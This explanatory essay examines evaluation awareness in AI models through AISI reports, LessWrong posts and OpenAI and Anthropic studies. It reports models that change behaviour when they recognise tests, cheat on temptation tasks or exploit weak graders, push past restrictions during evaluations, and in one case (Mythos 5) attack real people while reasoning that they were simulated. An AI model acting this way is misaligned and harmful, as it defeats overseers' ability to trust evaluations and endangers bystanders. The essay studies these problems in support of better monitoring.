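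Frontier models now think about evaluation very often in some tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

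A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 20% of real situations and recognizes 96% of tests. If recognition never changes its behaviour, the tests will correctly measure 20% misbehaviour. If recognition prevents half of the misbehaviour that would otherwise occur in those tests, they will measure 10.4%, and if it prevents all of it, 0.8%. The recognition rate is 96% in all three cases, so a developer can't use it to judge how far to trust the result.

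Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring the effect. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the report that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2. A judge rated records of the model's internal activity from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the report gives little or no indication of how the choices changed. The 43% would include transcripts in which the model became more reckless as well as those in which it became more careful.

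Changing only what the model is told gives better evidence of cause. In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Telling the model in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

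The post describes a few days' work that peralice calls very tentative. The comparison uses one task and one change to the prompt, which peralice picked as the most telling one from an earlier post. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other temptation tasks, yet it seemed to exploit weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5. That pattern would fit a model that has learned to recognize tests of honesty, but Fable 5.2 might instead have learned only to resist the more obvious temptations.

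In a larger OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The study covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what would be expected if they were behaving well to impress the evaluators.

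Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. The correct objective and a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions, and the gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent that thinks it is taking a test of persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use. This may help reconcile the two experiments, since peralice's added line both announced a test and stated that it measured behaviour.

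A model's belief that a situation isn't real can also accompany much worse conduct. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model seemed to think it was in a test.

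Recognizing a test could thus become a universal exploit, but only for a model that also guesses what the evaluator wants to see and acts on that guess. New questions wouldn't remove the exploit if they carried the same signs as the old ones. None of these studies varied how often the questions changed, so whether refreshing helps remains untested. They do offer a different kind of check, since OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between evaluations and real use, which can reveal a problem that every test in a pool shares.
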